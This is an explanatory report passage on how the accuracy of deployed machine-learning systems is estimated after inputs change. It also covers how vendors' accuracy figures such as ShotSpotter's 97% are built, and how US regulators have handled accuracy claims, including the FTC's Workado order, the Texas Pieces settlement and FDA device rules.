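Even then, the monitor can measure the wrong kind of error. Darabi and colleagues used it to switch between their model and a conventional method, choosing whichever had the lower estimated error. In a test with changing channels, 33% to 39% of data blocks failed to decode with switching, compared with 16% to 17% with the conventional method alone. The model's errors were smaller on average but of a kind that did more harm to decoding. The study was a simulation, so the rates on a real network may differ.

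### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled inputs. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the model's confidence in its own answers:

1. Run the model on labelled validation cases, which come from the same source as the training data, and record its accuracy and its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of validation cases below it equals the error rate.
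3. Run the model on unlabelled live cases. The share above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

If the model gets 92% of the validation cases right, the threshold is set so that 8% of them fall below it. If 15% of live cases then fall below the same threshold, the estimated live accuracy is 85%. The estimate is correct as long as the share of cases below the threshold still equals the share the model gets wrong when the inputs change, even if they are not the same cases.

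They don't always stay equal. The cat-or-dog classifier described earlier would be almost certain that a horse was a dog, so ATC would count that answer as correct.

Concept shift is a more serious problem because ATC cannot detect it. If the economy worsens and the same mix of loan applicants starts to default more often, the inputs and the model's confidence do not change, so ATC still estimates 92% accuracy.

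Every method that estimates accuracy without new labels, whatever its formula, needs an assumption about how inputs relate to answers that the new inputs alone cannot confirm. Such a method has only the model, the old labelled data and the new inputs. Suppose the model would be 92% accurate in one economy and 72% accurate in another, with identical applicants in both. The method would receive the same data in either case, so it must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 10 points in one of them.

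Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they checked whether a method ranked the models in the order of their true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. The table shows ATC and a method called Agreement, which predicts a model's accuracy from how often it gives the same answers as other models:

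| Dataset | Kind of shift | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | The ImageNet retest | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group only | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | Worst group only | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Worst group only | 0.05 | −0.53 |

ATC scored above 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets and Agreement on 20, so both are often useful for choosing between models. Both failed on images from a new hospital and on groups that models misclassify because of a shortcut, where an operator might need them most. In CelebA, models learn that blond hair usually goes with women, so they classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested individual categories in a dataset of drawings and photographs that had no strong shortcut.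 ATC scored 0.74 to 0.88 on these, so the shortcut is a more likely cause of the failures than the use of subgroups.

These results overstate how useful the methods are to the owner of a single model, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a perfect rank correlation.

### Disagreement between plausible models

Another approach looks for inputs on which the training data leave the answer open. If several models fit the familiar data equally well but give different answers on the new data, they cannot all be right. Nguyen and colleagues use this idea in D3M, which raises an alarm when a model has probably got worse:

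1. Train a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input, as well as one main answer.
2. Draw many batches of familiar data that the model did not train on. For each batch, sample many sets of alternative answers and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main answers.
3. Do the same for a batch of live inputs. Raise an alarm if its highest disagreement rate exceeds 90% of the rates from the familiar batches.

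By design, about one unchanged batch in ten sets off a false alarm, which means roughly three a month for an operator who checks daily. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with known losses of accuracy. They compared it with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, and with CTST, which trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm:

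| Method | Cases per batch | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10 retest | Tissue images, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M | 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| D3M | 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| CTST | 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The CIFAR-10 retest shows the advantage of disagreement most clearly. The new pictures look much like the old ones, so CTST almost never detected a change. But models make more errors on the new pictures, and D3M usually raised an alarm. On the heart data, CTST did better, and D3M's results varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points in its detection rate with 50 cases.

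Detectron was often more sensitive than D3M but, unlike D3M, it needs the original training data after release and has to retrain models for each check. A hospital may not be allowed to keep that data on the device.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on models that used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy on later patients, and D3M gave few false alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop. D3M's guarantees hold only under assumptions about the shift. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, all plausible models may give the same outdated answer.

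For a language model, an operator can ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers match. The MedLog site in San Diego did this with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which answered questions about patients' notes for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the patient had an infection. Because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, agreement is more useful for deciding which questions people should audit first than for measuring accuracy.

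### Changed customers or broken data

The right assumption depends on why the inputs changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing* (October 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a software fault has replaced their activity with zeros, although their behaviour has not changed.

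The researchers created each situation, and then both together, and tried two existing ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a combination of precision and sensitivity that runs from 0 to 1. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled customers who resemble the new ones. Optimal transport matches each new customer with an old one and borrows the old customer's label. The table shows the average error of each estimate:

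| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it did worse than assuming no change. When both causes were present, neither method beat that assumption.

The proposed alternative uses the system's logs to find out what broke. Suppose they show that age is missing for 60% of live customers and that the software fills the gap with 33. The method deletes age from 60% of the old labelled customer records and fills in 33 there too. It then reweights the old records to match the live customers on inputs the fault did not affect, such as country, and scores the model against the old labels. Engineers can rerun the test without one of the faults to see which repair to make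 first.

The researchers tested the method on twelve public datasets and records of subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, using six kinds of simulated fault. In the main experiments, they assumed the operator had already identified each fault, which is often the hard part in practice. The method also assumes customers who match on the unaffected inputs behave as they did before, so it cannot detect a concept shift among them.

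### Finding which subgroups lost accuracy

Once an operator has labels from both the old setting and the new one, it can look for the groups of people for whom the model's accuracy dropped most. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SHIFT. It uses half of the data to find a subgroup for whom accuracy seems to have dropped, and the other half to test whether the drop could be due to chance. The operator chooses in advance how large a subgroup must be, such as 5% of people, and how large a drop matters.

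SHIFT separates the loss due to covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, from the loss due to concept shift, a change in the correct answers for the same inputs. In the example at the start of the report, a rise in rare inputs from 5% to 25% raised the overall error rate from 2.95% to 10.75%. If concept shift then raised the error rate on rare inputs from 40% to 50%, the overall error rate would reach 13.25%. Covariate shift would account for 7.8 percentage points of the increase and concept shift for 2.5.

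If SHIFT finds a subgroup with a large loss from either cause, it tests which inputs could explain it. It flags every input that the data cannot rule out as an explanation, so it may flag many when the dataset is small. In simulations where only one subgroup changed, SHIFT detected a change in the correct answers 56% of the time and a change in the inputs 94% of the time. The better of two standard tests detected these changes 26% and 46% of the time, respectively.

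Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska census data and applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT linked the drop to demographic variables. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, while updating it only for the affected subgroup and variables raised it to 0.748. The margins of error overlap, so the narrower update may not be better.

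In a second case, a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was moved from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. If that subgroup was about equally common at both hospitals, it accounts for the entire average loss. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both kinds of change, which suggested that the variable meant something different at each hospital. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected it, SHIFT no longer found a subgroup with a significant loss from changed inputs.

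## How production accuracy figures are built and what they leave out

To publish an accuracy figure for a live system, a vendor has to decide which cases to include, what counts as an error and who judges the answers. Each decision can change the figure by several percentage points, even if the model stays the same.

### One system, many figures

Take a system that reads invoices for an accounts department. In October it receives 10,000 invoices, reads 8,000 itself and passes the 2,000 it is least sure about to staff. It gets 160 of its 8,000 wrong, so it is 98% accurate on the cases it keeps. Suppose it would be 70% accurate on the rest. If it answered everything, its accuracy would be

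0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 70% = 92.4%

If staff get 95% of their share right, the service as a whole is 97.4% accurate. All three figures are true, but a customer who sees only the 98% cannot tell that a fifth of the invoices still need a person. The vendor could also raise the 98% by having the system send more of the difficult invoices to staff.

The same month of work can produce many other figures:

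| What the vendor counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Invoices the system kept, with any error counted | 98.0% |
| The same, but only errors in the amount or the payee (half of all errors) | 99.0% |
| The same, after staff have checked every invoice and fixed three quarters of the errors | 99.5% |
| The same, but only errors that a supplier complained about (one in five) | 99.6% |
| Single fields instead of whole invoices (ten per invoice, one wrong on each faulty invoice) | 99.8% |
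| Handwritten invoices only (400 of the 8,000, with 80 of the errors) | 80.0% |
| Kept invoices, if fraudsters had doctored 2% of them and fooled the system half the time | 97.0% |

Counting errors by field instead of by invoice divides the error rate by ten, though just as many invoices contain a mistake, and the change is easy to overlook. Many services routinely have staff correct the software's output, but the accuracy figure then describes people and software together. The case of Presto, a restaurant-technology company that did not fully disclose how much its voice-ordering system relied on human workers, shows why customers and investors need to know this.

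The source of the labels matters as well. Epic's figure for its first sepsis model, for instance, rested partly on billing codes.

An accuracy figure also applies only to the period and model version it was measured on. If an update in November lowers accuracy to 96%, the October figure is out of date, although it may stay on the vendor's website for years. A vendor that waits for the results and then reports the best period overstates accuracy even if the model's performance never changes. If true accuracy is 97% all year and the vendor audits 400 random cases a month, the best of the twelve monthly scores will typically be about 98.4%.

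A figure from a small audit therefore needs its margin of error beside it.

### Complaints as a count of errors

Many vendors learn of errors only when users report them. Suppose a system sends 10,000 alerts and receives 300 complaints, all of them justified. The vendor can report

1 − 300 / 10,000 = 97%

If users report only one error in ten, there were really 3,000 errors, and the true figure is

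1 − 300 / (0.10 × 10,000) = 70%

The complaints alone cannot show which is right. Users may not notice an error, may have no time to report it, or may have stopped reporting because nothing happened last time. If the vendor also decides which complaints are valid and accepts 200 of the 300, its figure rises to 98%.

Auditing a random 200 of the alerts that drew no complaint would settle the matter, because the sample would contain about 56 errors if the true figure were 70% and none if it were 97%.

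### The basis of ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that police departments pay to use to detect gunfire. Software filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire and locates the rest. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, so any accuracy figure covers the software and the reviewers together.

ShotSpotter, now called SoundThinking, has claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. The company said that the figures came directly from police departments' reports and that a data science firm had independently confirmed them. It commissioned that confirmation, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and puts accuracy at 97.69%.

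Edgeworth counted four kinds of error: alerts when nobody had fired a gun, shootings the system detected but dismissed, shootings it missed, and shootings it placed more than 25 metres from the true location. The false alert rate was 0.36%, about a sixth of the total error rate.

This count included an error only if a police department reported it and ShotSpotter agreed after reviewing the report. Edgeworth compared the company's records with the scorecards ShotSpotter sends to clients and recalculated the percentages. This checked the arithmetic but not whether ShotSpotter's labels were correct.

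Edgeworth checked whether departments that rarely report errors had inflated the result. When it removed the 10% of clients that reported errors least often, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, for example from 97.39% to 96.65% in 2019, so the 97% figure was not produced by a few clients that rarely report. But the check only compares clients with each other, so accuracy would look just as stable if every department reported only one in ten of its false alerts.

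### What the Chicago and New York audits counted

Two city audits used what officers found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts. One of them, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them.

Those 4,556 alerts are 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 that remain after excluding the 8,346 with no recorded outcome. Both percentages appear in the report. The inspectors also kept up to 8,379 alerts that the dispatch database marked as duplicates, whereas New York's auditors removed duplicates. The 4,556 include cases of illegal gun possession, so some may not have involved a shot.

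The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, from June 2024, gives a more useful breakdown. It divides the 940 alerts of June 2023 into three groups:

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, because officers found too little evidence | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

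ShotSpotter's precision that month, the share of its alerts that were really gunfire, could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. The low figure assumes that every unconfirmed alert was false, and the high figure assumes that every one was real. Leaving out the unconfirmed alerts gives 122 out of 169, or 72%, but there is no good reason to think that the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire at the same rate.

The city's contract with ShotSpotter used a different measure again, with a target of 90%:

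published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

A false alert raises this score because it adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter published 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts for slammed doors and fireworks would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings. Nothing suggests that the company did this, but it would have benefited under the contract if it had.

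The formula also counts alerts without any confirmation, but it counts a miss only if the police know that a shooting took place. In the months that the auditors sampled, 8% to 20% of alerts across the city were confirmed as shootings. If 20% of Manhattan's 105 alerts that February were confirmed, ShotSpotter detected 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%. This is a rough estimate, since the 20% comes from a different month and from all five boroughs.

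SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) says it is "absolutely false" that the company is not contractually liable for false alerts. Other contracts may penalise false alerts, but the New York formula does not.

The city's response-time figures also depended on the choice of comparison. In public data, officers appeared to reach ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than emergency calls, but those calls included robberies, burglaries and other serious crimes. When the auditors compared ShotSpotter only with calls about outdoor gunfire, the advantage shrank to 1 minute 38 seconds.

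### The company's reply

In its letter responding to the New York audit, SoundThinking (2024) mainly argued that missing evidence does not make an alert false. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and people who fire other guns may pick the casings up or shoot from a car. Witnesses often refuse to talk. The letter also cites a 2018 police estimate that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents in the city are not reported to 911. The police department raised similar objections.

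The argument is sound as far as it goes, but New York City Comptroller Brad Lander later ignored it. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he said that false positives sent officers out to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. That figure counts all 771 unconfirmed alerts as false.

But the same argument undermines the company's own 0.5% figure. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether somebody fired a gun there, so has little basis for reporting an error.

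The dispute can be reduced to one unknown. Let e be the chance that officers find evidence after an alert for real gunfire. Then

precision = share of alerts confirmed / e

With 13% of alerts confirmed, precision is 26% if officers find evidence after half of real shootings (e = 50%), and 52% if e is 25%. For precision to reach 95%, e would have to be about 14%, so officers would find nothing after about six out of seven real shootings. A city could estimate e by firing blanks at random places and times, but the city would have to leave the kind of evidence that real shootings leave. It could also check how often officers find casings or witnesses at shootings already known from video.

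The 47 unfounded alerts are harder for the company to explain. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* defines a false positive as an alert sent when there was no gunfire, and repeats the 0.5% rate. By the police's classification, 5% of the June 2023 alerts in New York fit that definition. One month in one city may be unusual, and the 0.5% comes from other years. Still, if departments formally reported about one false alert in ten, we would expect a tenfold gap like this.

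SoundThinking also argues that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire, since it comes with a recording, a time and a location. Using alerts to measure accuracy in this way is circular, because the company's own reviewers made the judgement in question. The recordings would be good evidence if outside experts classified a random sample of them without knowing what ShotSpotter had decided. The company's letter includes recordings of what it considers obvious gunshots from incidents that the police never confirmed. These support the claim that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but they can't show how many because the company chose the examples.

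*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that the company largely skipped the validation testing and error-rate analysis that a forensic method needs. SoundThinking says it has published validation results.

A system with many false alerts may still be worth having. In 33 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings, nobody had called the emergency number, so ShotSpotter may have been the only reason officers came. The true share of such shootings could be higher, because a call is one way a shooting gets confirmed. But officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts that were unfounded or could not be confirmed.

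### ShotSpotter's position in late 2026

Cities have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now changing its plan to test gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that on 18 November the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay. Detroit's council voted five to four in June to renew its ShotSpotter contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

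In February 2025, New York's comptroller declined to register the ShotSpotter renewal for procedural reasons, including an extra year that procurement rules did not allow. The audit played no part in the decision. SoundThinking (2026) has since reported that the police department renewed two delayed contracts in 2025, one of which may have been for ShotSpotter.

Phoenix uses a competing system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that the city council voted on 2 December to spend up to $6.1 million on another five years of the system. The police credit FireFLY with cutting response times in the targeted areas from 18 minutes to 12. That is a useful result, but it doesn't show how many of the alerts were real.

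### What developers publish

The auditors could closely examine ShotSpotter's accuracy figure because two cities had recorded what officers found. Many other products have no public accuracy figure.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 17-point scale covered matters such as the data and the model's performance. The average score was 3.3, and scores rose by only 0.88 points on average after the FDA issued guidelines in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance metric. The scores measure only what a hospital can read before buying a device. The FDA may have seen more, and a device with a poor score may still work well.

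*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 authorised devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation.

The study is only weak evidence that the missing validation caused the recalls. If about half of all devices report no clinical study, many recalled devices will lack one by chance alone. Widely sold devices may also attract more reports of faults, and some recalls have nothing to do with the model. The early timing of the recalls is more informative, because it suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that testing before release had missed.

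*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

The index added companies and changed its questions between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall. It also gives credit for disclosure regardless of content, so a developer could score well by publishing bad results in full.

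### One headline number or a fuller report

The best argument for a single accuracy figure is that buyers can compare it across products, since few will read a technical report on each one. But figures are comparable only if every vendor follows the same rules, as RobustBench requires for image classifiers. ShotSpotter's 97% and New York's 90% target aren't comparable, because reported false alerts count as errors in the first and as successes in the second.

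Confidentiality is another reason to publish less, because results for a small subset of the data can reveal a client's business or even identify a patient. New York's police department also worried that people unfamiliar with its shooting data would misinterpret them. The New York City Comptroller replied that the requested figures, such as the number of alerts and the share confirmed, were not inherently confidential. That seems right for citywide totals, but less so for results from only twelve patients.

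Publishing details can also help attackers. A report that identified which doctored invoices fool a system would show people how to commit fraud. That is a good reason to withhold the inputs that work, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often they work. ShotSpotter, for example, keeps the exact locations of its sensors secret even from the New York police, but it could publish its false alerts without revealing those locations.

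A fuller report lets customers estimate accuracy on their own inputs, which they can't do from the invoice system's headline figure of 98% alone. The system is 80% accurate on handwritten invoices and about 99% accurate on the others. A customer whose invoices are 30% handwritten can expect about 93% accuracy, provided the system keeps the same share of each kind.

Readers can miss the important numbers in a long report, so it is probably more practical to give a headline figure with its main conditions beside it. For the invoice system, a few sentences would be enough: "In October 2026, version 4 made no errors on 98% of the invoices it processed itself, give or take 0.6 points. Staff who had not seen its answers checked a random sample of 2,000. It passed 20% of all invoices to people. On handwritten invoices it was 80% accurate, give or take 8 points. We have not tested it on doctored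 invoices."

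## What customers must be told about accuracy and its limits

No general US law requires a seller to publish an accuracy figure for an AI product, but advertising law requires a seller that publishes one to have evidence for it. Medical-device law and the European Union's AI Act require some sellers to test their products and describe the results. These rules mostly cover what a customer learns at the time of sale, although a model's accuracy can fall afterwards.

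### Evidence that matches the advertised use

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a factual claim about a product as an implied promise that the seller already has a reasonable basis for it, which lawyers call substantiation. A seller who makes a claim before having that evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. How much evidence the seller needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. A seller who advertises a figure such as 98% accuracy implies that someone has tested the product, and so needs a test to support the figure.

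The test also has to match the advertised use. People who see a detector advertised for marketing text will assume its accuracy figure applies to marketing text. A test on scientific abstracts, however large, does not support that assumption.

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, offered limited free use of its AI Content Detector from November 2022. From September 2023 to August 2024, it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Users pasted in text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green depending on how machine-written it seemed. Workado claimed in its advertisements that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

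According to the FTC's complaint, Workado did not build or train the model. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online under the name RoBERTa-academic-detector. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other programs in the advertisements. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and posted all the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic test and ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

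The FTC was itself imprecise about the metric. Its April 2025 press release gave 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it correctly flagged, and its best overall accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the detector correctly cleared about 95.8% of the human texts, because 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%, while a coin toss would have cleared about half.

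In such a mix, about 93% of the texts the detector flagged would be AI-written, but so would about a third of the texts it cleared. The coin-toss comparison is therefore reasonable for marketers, who wanted to know whether anyone could tell that AI had written their copy, but it would mislead a teacher who wanted to know how often the detector wrongly flags a student's own writing.

Workado could lawfully have advertised 98.3% accuracy at distinguishing research abstracts written by ChatGPT from those written by people, but few marketers would have paid $49 a month for that.

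### The Workado order

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Workado paid nothing, but according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), each later violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

The April text of the order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), lasts 20 years and covers any Workado product that detects AI-made content. Its main terms are:

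- Workado may make a claim about a detector's effectiveness only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. It needs that evidence when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it.
- It must keep its test data, its statistical analyses and its records of how it kept training and test data apart. It must also keep any documents explaining why the test data, including their distribution, suit the expected uses.
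- For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any evidence that casts doubt on the claim, including customer complaints.
- It must email its detector subscribers a notice in the FTC's wording.
- It must report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years.

The evidence must also be recent enough by the standards of the field. This matters for a detector, whose accuracy can fall when new language models start to write differently. The text doesn't require Workado to update anything. It is less demanding than CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* suggests, which interprets it as a duty to repeat the tests and update the software with every public claim.

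The order probably requires Workado to keep its evidence for the regulator but not to publish it. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. But the April text contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a provision on public statements. The FTC's summary of the final order doesn't list the duty either.

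In its email to subscribers, Workado says that it claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC says it had no proof, and that it has stopped making the claim. The email includes neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2% figure, so subscribers can't tell from it how far to trust a sentence the tool marks green.

EPIC (2025), a privacy group unrelated to the company behind the sepsis model, asked the FTC to require independent testing before Workado made any more claims, arguing mainly that ordinary buyers can't test a detector themselves. The FTC's summary of the final order includes no such requirement. Independent testing alone would not have prevented this case, because the students' tests were already independent and their published results included unfavourable ones, but Workado chose the result that did not apply to its customers.

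EPIC's letter also shows how easily one metric can be mistaken for another. It describes Epic's sepsis model as 76% to 83% accurate in the company's marketing and about 63% accurate in a later study, but these figures are AUCs, not accuracies.

### Pieces Technologies and the meaning of a metric

A Texas settlement dealt with how a seller defines its metric. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, uses generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General reported that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

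Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised two rates of hallucination (false or misleading output): a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. A hospital can't tell from these figures how a critical error differs from a severe one, or what the company counted.

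The number of severe errors depends heavily on whether the error rate is per summary or per statement. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain one. If the rate were instead per statement, and each summary had 20 statements, there would be about 1,080 severe errors, and a doctor reading one summary would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering one.

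Such a low rate is also hard to prove. By the 3/n formula, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would require reviewers to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

Texas alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate", but its announcement contained no other estimate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and said that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the summaries contained a serious error.

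The settlement imposed no fine. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) quotes its central term, which requires Pieces to disclose the definition and calculation method of any metric it advertises. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Under that alternative, a hospital could learn that a figure was correct but not what it meant.

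Pieces must also warn all current and future customers in writing about any harmful uses it knows of or reasonably could know of, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Under Texas law, breaking these commitments counts as initial proof of a consumer-law violation, which the company would have to rebut. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it on request after one year.

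Pieces has to define a metric only if it advertises one, so it could avoid this duty by dropping the numbers and calling its product "highly accurate", which would tell hospitals even less. The settlement's separate ban on unsubstantiated claims would still cover that phrase, but a regulator would find the phrase harder to disprove than a specific rate.

### Federal policy on AI claims in late 2026

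The FTC has since become more cautious about regulating AI, but it has not relaxed its rule on advertising claims. In late 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes the head of the agency's consumer bureau, who objected to condemning a service simply because people could misuse it. That objection does not apply to a seller whose own advertisements are false.

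In July 2026 the FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the proposal targets deliberate design choices that make a system put an undisclosed aim ahead of the user's. Despite its title, the proposal has little to do with error rates, and a vendor whose model simply gets worse has not made such a choice. A company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do.

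The proposal also argues that federal law can override state laws that require such steering, with Colorado's AI Act as the main example. The Pieces settlement looks safe from this argument because it rests on an ordinary state ban on deception and does not require the company to change any output. An FTC (2026) press release set a 31 July deadline for comments on the proposal.

In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service. In September the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that existing consumer law covers companies whose AI agents cause harm, and that this was not the time for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* also describes reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, over their controls on agents.

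### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, whereas the FTC usually acts after the advertising has run. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because the maker showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

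Much hospital software falls outside these rules. The law's definition of a device excludes administrative tools and some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the FDA exempted more such tools through revised guidance in early 2026.

For software that does count as a device, only some of the FDA's documents create duties:

| Rule or document | Status | Effect on the maker |
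|---|---|---|
| Device law and regulations | Binding | Must report serious harm and certain malfunctions to the FDA, run a quality system and avoid misleading labels |
| Change control plans (2022 law) | Optional, but the maker must follow an accepted plan to use it | Can make planned changes without a new application |
| Guidance on those plans, August 2025 | Final, recommendations only | Advice on what a plan for an AI device should contain |
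| Guidance on the whole life of an AI device, January 2025 | Draft, recommendations only | Advice on testing, labels and monitoring |
| Request for comment on real-world performance, September 2025 | Closed on 1 December 2025 | None |

The January 2025 draft is the closest the FDA has come to describing a full accuracy disclosure. It recommends that labels cover the data behind the model, its known limitations, and its measured performance, including in relevant groups of patients. It offers a model card, a short standard summary, as one format. It also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release and telling users the results.

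Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said at a 2026 conference that the agency was still considering comments on the draft and planned to issue a final version. The final version would still be a recommendation, though a maker who ignored it might face more questions during review.

Change control plans cover updates. The maker of an X-ray model might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners and release each new version only if sensitivity on a fixed test set hasn't fallen. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those versions without applying again, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The 2022 law also lets the FDA require a notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

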